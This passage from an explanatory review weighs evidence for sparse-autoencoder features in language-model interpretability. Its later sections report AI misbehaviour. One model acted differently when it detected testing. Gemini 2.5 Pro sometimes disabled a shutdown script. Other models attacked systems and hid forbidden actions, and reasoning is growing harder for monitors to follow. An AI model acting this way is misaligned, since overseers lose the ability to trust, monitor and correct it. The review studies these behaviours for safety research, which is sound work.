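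The version with directions kept near random is the only one that rivals the trained SAE at editing, and it leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that this constraint leaves practically no chance of any feature pointing straight at a given concept, but the features may have learned to point partly towards it. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, detection fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, though a feature could still have a cosine of 0.31 with a concept.

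Korznikov and colleagues argue that testing SAE features one at a time is fair because people label and steer individual features. Defending SAEs by saying that concepts belong to groups of features would, they argue, give up the main reason for using SAEs. When they tested detection with the best five features together, the trained SAEs beat the best random version by only 3% to 8%. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

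### Retraining the dictionary

If a feature belongs to the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of a feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

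Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their firing less often. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. An SAE with the basic sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed 83% of the variance, versus 89% for the main design. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. Retraining can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in label scores.

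Features that fail to reappear may still describe something real. Suppose one SAE describes part of the activation with four directions a, b, c and d, all of length 1 and at right angles. Another SAE uses these four:

(a + b + c + d)/2
(a + b − c − d)/2
(a − b + c − d)/2
(a − b − c + d)/2

They also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every original direction, so no feature in one SAE matches any feature in the other. But both sets span the same four-dimensional subspace of the activation space.

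Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace covered by the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Features for those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, while features for the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This supports the idea that SAEs from different runs divide up the same subspace differently, though the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. In GPT-2, the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down the feature's direction only a little.

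*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that there is no single correct set of features. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, features change with the size of the dictionary, and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Where a larger dictionary splits a general feature into specific ones, there may be nothing in the model that makes one division more correct than the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not enough to determine the model's mechanism. But the dictionaries are not arbitrary, since about half of the GPT-2 features reappeared in nearly every run.

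Suppose an explanation names one "Texas" feature as the reason for the answer "Austin", and a second SAE has no such feature. The result of an intervention still holds, because removing the same direction has the same effect on the model whichever SAE found it. But the researcher has less reason to say that the model treats Texas as a single unit, since the second SAE might split the information between a feature for Texan cities and a feature for Texan law. It would be safer to make the claim about a group of features or a subspace, and to check it by repeating the analysis with the second SAE.

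Explanations that name several features are more fragile. If each of four features independently has a 75% chance of reappearing, all four will reappear only 32% of the time. Features that matter to an answer probably reappear more often, because stable features tend to have larger effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even a feature that always reappears can have the wrong label.

### Plain directions and probes

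The choice of SAE can also affect how well its features control a model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 SAEs on an astronomy model and used a direction from each to change the model's behaviour. All 15 directions worked better than a random direction of the same length, but only two worked better than a difference in means, which is the average activation when a property is present minus the average when it is absent. SAEs with the same size and sparsity but different random starts differed by up to 18.4 percentage points, and their reconstruction errors did not predict which would work best.

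There is a simple reason why a difference in means is hard to beat. Every activation is h = b + Dz + e, where e is the part that the SAE misses, so

difference in mean h = D × (difference in mean z) + difference in mean e

The plain direction includes what every feature contributes and whatever the SAE failed to capture. A few selected features contain only part of this. They could still work better if the rest were irrelevant, for example if it reflected that the texts with the property happened to be longer.

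A 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues tested methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Plain differences in means scored 84.5, and differences in means computed from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the settings were not fully matched. The plain method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. But the result agrees with AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where simple baselines also outperformed SAEs.

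Probes trained directly on the activations also compete strongly with SAEs at detecting concepts. Some favourable results for SAEs come from comparisons with probes that read only the last token of a text. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage of SAE classifiers that did the same may come from the weaker baseline. The studies also differ in their models, data and methods of selecting features, so the weaker baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

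Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs in 2025, including on detecting harmful intent, and made SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work and AxBench as evidence that other methods often outperform SAEs in practice. A company that wants to screen requests and can collect labelled examples of harmful ones therefore has good reason to try a probe first.

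SAEs have come close to simpler methods in some cases. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small decides which of two names should complete a sentence. They computed a direction for each name by averaging the activations on sentences where that name played a given role and subtracting the overall average. This requires labelled sentences, which SAE training does not. Some newer SAE designs could edit the names about as effectively, which is a good result for a method without labels. However, these SAEs were trained on sentences from the same task, and other tasks vary in less orderly ways.

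### Whether features are better for discovery

Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A probe or a difference in means needs examples labelled for a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE needs no labels, so it can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable set of features can help with such exploration.

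This fits the results above, because researchers gave the simpler methods labelled examples of the concept to detect or control. Discoveries also support it, such as the feature for morally dubious characters that OpenAI researchers found. To build a probe for such characters, someone would have had to suspect already that they were involved.

But if the purpose is discovery, SAEs should be compared with other methods of exploration, and they have not done especially well against those. In the blind tests with planted flaws, investigators did better by having the model continue plain text, or by describing its activations in words, than by using SAEs. However, planted flaws may not represent what researchers would find in ordinary models.

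SAEs may also miss the concepts we most need to find. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Three of four SAE designs reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. A dangerous behaviour that occurs only in unusual circumstances could easily depend on a rare direction.

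Chance findings also do the most harm in exploration, because the researcher searches the whole dictionary without a hypothesis. Even the partly random dictionaries contained features with sensible labels, such as one for expressions about future events and deadlines. Such a feature may reflect a pattern in the texts without showing anything about how the model uses that pattern. A researcher who finds an interesting feature can treat its label as a suggestion, collect new examples of the concept, and train a probe on them. The cases the feature misses then matter less, because the probe is used to detect the concept instead.

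## What evidence each kind of claim needs

A feature can be reliable enough to help researchers choose an experiment but far too unreliable to justify releasing a model. Researchers have proposed several standards for how much evidence is enough. They largely agree that a label and a list of examples prove little. They disagree about whether a feature must correspond to something in the model, and about whether a useful result is evidence for the explanation behind it.

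### Grades for four kinds of claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim separately:

| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a certain meaning | Selected examples on which it fires | The label predicts firing on new texts, with and without the concept | The label also survives near misses and counterexamples, and does not fit similar features equally well |
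| It predicts an outcome | A correlation in the data used to find it | It predicts well on new data, compared with a suitable baseline | It also works in new settings, and checks rule out confounding and leaked answers |
| It plays a role in the computation | Features that fire together, or an edit without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests that vary only the meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
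| It gives control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Fair comparisons with other methods, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A grade applies to one claim under stated conditions, so the same study can receive several grades. For instance, swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas example is at least moderate evidence that the swapped features play a role in the computation, but only weak evidence for any single label.

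Claims about control also depend on what information the method is given in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss LatDefuse, a 2026 method for correcting answers that misleading documents have made wrong. It adjusts features until the model gives the correct answer, which someone has to supply. Its successes show that an edit can restore the correct answer, but not that the method could correct mistakes nobody has noticed.

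The rubric's main weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds. A label that predicts a feature's firing correctly on 65% of new texts and one that does so on 99% could both be graded "moderate". A grade is therefore hard to use without the measured error rates.

### From a detectable property to a mechanism

The rubric takes the feature as given and asks what the evidence supports. Hu and colleagues instead treat the feature itself as a hypothesis. They propose five principles, which amount to five questions:

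1. Is this the right unit of explanation, or would a neuron, a group of features or a whole subspace explain the behaviour better?
2. Does the model use the information that the unit carries?
3. What does the unit do with it?
4. How do the roles of different units fit together?
5. What stays the same in other prompts, training runs or models?

The answer to the last question can change the answer to the first. If individual features differ between dictionaries but span the same subspace, the subspace may be the better unit. Every answer also depends on the measurement method. For example, patching results can vary with how the researcher corrupts the prompt and scores the effect.

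The difference between the second question and the third is easy to overlook. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's singing gets worse at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden change disrupted other regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would have made the silenced region look more essential than it is. Ablating a feature is also a sudden change, and it may disrupt later layers even if the feature ordinarily plays a small role.

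Combining edits can reveal how parts interact. In mice preparing a movement, activity on one side of a motor region quickly recovers after researchers briefly silence that side. When they silence both sides, it does not recover before the movement is due. The two sides can therefore restore each other's activity, which neither experiment could have shown alone. Researchers can apply the same logic to features by ablating a group alone and then together with its suspected backups.

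These questions are useful for finding gaps in an argument, but Hu and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough to answer each one. A study can answer the second question with one prompt or with a thousand. The list and the rubric therefore work best together. Readers can use the questions to find a missing step and the grades to describe how well a test has filled it.

### Claims that go beyond the tested prompts

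*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses findings that fail on new inputs and causal claims that exceed the evidence. It uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates three kinds of question. Observations show which features and behaviours occur together. Interventions show how an edit changes a behaviour, usually on average over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims state what the model would have done on a particular prompt if something had been different.

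An average effect can hide effects on individual prompts. Suppose ablating a feature makes refusal 20 percentage points more likely on half of the prompts and 20 points less likely on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the feature affects refusal on every prompt.

A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a specific edit, such as an ablation, by running the same prompt with and without the edit. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic for claims of this kind. Claims about a concept are harder to test, such as "the model would have declined if it had known that it lacked the answer". The researcher would need an edit that changes only the model's estimate of its own knowledge, and nobody can be sure that a given feature provides one.

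Testing more prompts helps only if they vary in ways that could affect the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B, where the gain on a standard test of film reviews was 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another. Someone who tested thousands of reviews with only the first template would have estimated the gain precisely without learning that it depended on the template.

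### Whether the feature belongs to the model

The mechanistic validity framework, a set of criteria published online, is the harshest of these standards. Its authors apply it to SAEs in *Case Study: SAE Features* and borrow their questions from five fields:

- From the philosophy of science, they ask whether any result could refute the label.
- From neuroscience, they ask whether removing or activating the feature changes the behaviour it is supposed to affect, and only that behaviour.
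- From pharmacology, they ask how the effect grows with the dose and what side effects it has.
- From measurement theory, they ask whether a second measurement would find the same feature.
- From interpretability itself, they ask whether the label claims more than the evidence supports.

According to one assessment, most features in a typical dictionary are only "Proposed", the lowest grade, and the best come close to "Causally suggestive". One of the best is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic researchers found in a Claude model in 2024. Setting it to about five times its typical strength produces text clearly about the bridge. At ten times or more, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Nobody had measured the model's fluency and factual accuracy alongside this effect, so the side effects of a moderate increase were unknown.

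If researchers label a feature "deception" because the examples that activate it most strongly involve deception, using the same examples to confirm the label would be circular. They could test whether the feature also activates on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical lies, which resemble deception but are not deception.

Some of the framework's verdicts are too severe. Under the framework, the label "deception" would be in doubt if strengthening the feature did not increase deceptive outputs. But a feature can detect deception in a text without making the model deceive anyone. The failed experiment would refute a claim about what the feature controls, not the claim about what it means, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the two separately. The framework also treats poor agreement between dictionaries as a limit on every claim, but such disagreement does not weaken the result of an ablation,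 and many features do reappear reliably.

### Progress on tasks that matter

Another approach is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for more important future ones. For example, finding an aim that someone has trained into a model can stand in for finding the hidden aims of more powerful systems.

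They drew this lesson from their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they measured how well SAEs reconstructed activations with few active features. They now think this slowed them down, because nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from testing concrete predictions. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

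Some researchers want findings confirmed by a test that does not depend on interpretability concepts. They consider a feature's plausible label and some causal effect weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, such as more frequent blackmail, produced with a vector made from prompts about evaluation.

In existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They computed the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without an SAE.

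The edit was useful, but that does not show why it worked. It may have stopped the model from treating the situation as a test, revealing how it behaves when it treats a situation as real. It may also have pushed the model towards misbehaviour in some other way. Nanda and colleagues report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on more than whether the model mentions the test. They acknowledge that side effects are a core difficulty to rule out. One way to check for them is to apply the same edit in situations that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour rises there too, part of the 8% probably comes from the edit itself.

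A task can also reward the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such cases but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that the goals of understanding models and improving task scores do not coexist, because scores end up determining which work survives. In the comments on the original post, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone planned for results within ten years. Others replied that most progress is incremental.

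Nanda and colleagues partly address this problem by using a task to test their understanding of a model. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would stop this behaviour, and when they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is good evidence for their explanation, because a model determined to avoid shutdown would probably still have disabled the script sometimes.

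Success on a task supports an explanation only to the extent that a false explanation would have led to failure. Using a feature to screen for harmful requests is a poor test, because anything that correlates with harmful requests would work. Predicting which new prompts will cause the model to make a mistake is a much better test.

### Discoveries as the test of a method

In their 2025 case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues call such investigations "the best judge of a method's value" and compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. They present the cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

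In one example, researchers described to a model a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem, its second diagnosis in the attribution graph. This intermediate step would be hard to find by scoring the model's answers alone.

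Nanda and colleagues describe the later work of Lindsey's team as a looser version of their own approach. Lindsey's team explores freely and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. One project began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is. After a month or two of exploration, the team found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. The team needed that direction before it could ask whether strengthening it makes the model harder to manipulate.

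The main problem with judging a method by its discoveries is that people see only the successes. Suppose researchers try a method on 400 prompts and get a satisfying explanation for 100 of them, of which 70 are right. Their follow-up tests pass 63 of the right explanations and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. If they publish only the explanations that pass, about 86% of the published ones are correct. But on a new prompt, the method has only about a 16% chance (63 in 400) of producing a correct explanation that passes the tests. These numbers are invented, except that Lindsey and colleagues did get satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts.

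They acknowledge this selection. They also write that their method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison. Blind tests with planted flaws are one way to measure discovery, and SAEs have had mixed results in them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

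Part of the reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

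Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and it indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They checked such findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. Anthropic now uses monitors based on similar tools on deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

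This brings the Anthropic team closer to the DeepMind team's position and exposes it to the same objection. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Such monitors are most useful when a model writes nothing about what it is doing, but researchers then have the least to check the descriptions against.

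### Three claims about one false answer

The Karpathy case shows how much the grade depends on the claim. Each claim below goes further than the one before, and Lindsey and colleagues do not make the last one.

| Claim | Main tests so far | Main tests missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features mean "known answer" | Examples on which they fire, and a few questions about named people | Questions that separate knowing the answer from recognising the name | Weak |
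| Their misfire caused this false answer | Suppressing them here and activating them on a matching prompt | Setting them to exactly zero, equally large edits to other features, and other pathways | Moderate, but only just |
| Such misfires cause hallucinations in general | A few prompts in one model, and related features in other models | A random sample of false answers | Weak |

The first claim is based on very few prompts. The researchers identified the features using the question about Michael Jordan, so that question cannot also test the claim. The remaining questions are about Josh Batson, where the features were inactive, and Karpathy, where several were active although the model lacked the answer. The labels "known answer" and "familiar name" both predict the Batson result, but only "familiar name" predicts the Karpathy result.

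Two more questions could separate these labels. The first would ask for an obscure fact about a famous person, such as the title of Michael Jordan's first school essay. The second would ask about an unknown person but supply the answer: "Michael Batkin plays chess. Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" Features for a known answer should fire only on the second question, and features for a familiar name should fire only on the first. Testing a few dozen such pairs, with different people and subjects, could raise the grade for whichever label predicted the results. If neither did, the features might combine both properties or respond to something else that the four original prompts had in common.

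The evidence for the second claim is better because the intervention had the predicted effect in both directions. The researchers also measured an intermediate step, finding that suppressing the "known answer" features on the Karpathy prompt made the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features more active before the model declined. In terms of the five questions, this is good evidence that the model can use the features and some evidence about their role. The evidence would be stronger if the edit on the Jordan prompt had worked and the successful edits had used weaker interventions.

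The misfire is at most a partial explanation of the false answer. It could explain why the model gave an answer instead of declining, but not why it chose that particular paper. The researchers suggest that the paper was a reasonable guess for someone known for work on deep learning, but they did not trace that choice.

For the third claim, a single case shows only that at least one hallucination has this cause, and the related experiments on other models do not measure what share do. To estimate that share, researchers could collect 100 false answers at random from real conversations and set the misfiring features to zero in each. Suppose the model then declines to answer in 15 cases, rarely does so after equally large edits to other features, and still answers questions it had answered correctly. The estimated share would be about 15%, with a margin of error from roughly 9% to 23%. This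 would support a claim about some hallucinations, but not about hallucinations in general, and it would apply only to the model and kinds of conversation in the sample.

### How the standard rises with the cost of a mistake

A weak grade can be good enough if little depends on the claim. Suppose acting on an explanation brings a benefit B if it is right and a loss C if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability p that the explanation is right satisfies

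p > C / (B + C)

If testing a wrong hypothesis wastes one day and testing a right one saves ten, a hypothesis is worth testing when its probability is above about 9%. Even the first claim about Karpathy easily meets that standard. If the harm from a mistake would be a thousand times the benefit of a correct decision, the probability of being correct has to exceed 99.9%. No grade in the rubric corresponds to such a number, so a high-stakes decision also needs error rates measured on cases like those it will affect.

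The threshold also depends on the decision. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a release. Delay is then worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1%, and a single suspicious feature might well be enough to justify it. The same feature being inactive would rarely be enough to approve the release, because a feature that often misses its concept provides only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

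The evidence a feature-based explanation needs depends on its use. Moderate evidence may be enough to publish an explanation of one output, if the researchers include controls and limit the claim to that output. An engineer repairing a model needs strong evidence about the repair's side effects, but not a full account of the mechanism. A monitor needs measured rates of misses and false alarms on real traffic, including attempts to evade it. For now, a decision that a model is safe to release should combine feature-based evidence with behavioural tests and other independent methods, so that one method may catch a problem that another misses.

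Readers can judge whether a claim meets the standard for their purpose only if they know how the researchers arrived at it. A report on a feature-based explanation should state:

- which kind of claim it makes, and for which model and inputs;
- how the researchers found the feature, how many others they considered, and whether it reappears in a second dictionary;
- the label, the threshold for firing, and the hits, misses and misfires on texts that played no part in writing the label;
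- the strength of each edit compared with the feature's ordinary activity, and how many strengths and layers they tried;
- the effects of control edits, and any changes in outputs that should have stayed the same;
- how well the simplest alternative method did;
- the predictions that failed, and the share of prompts for which they found no explanation;
- what result would have led them to give up the claim.
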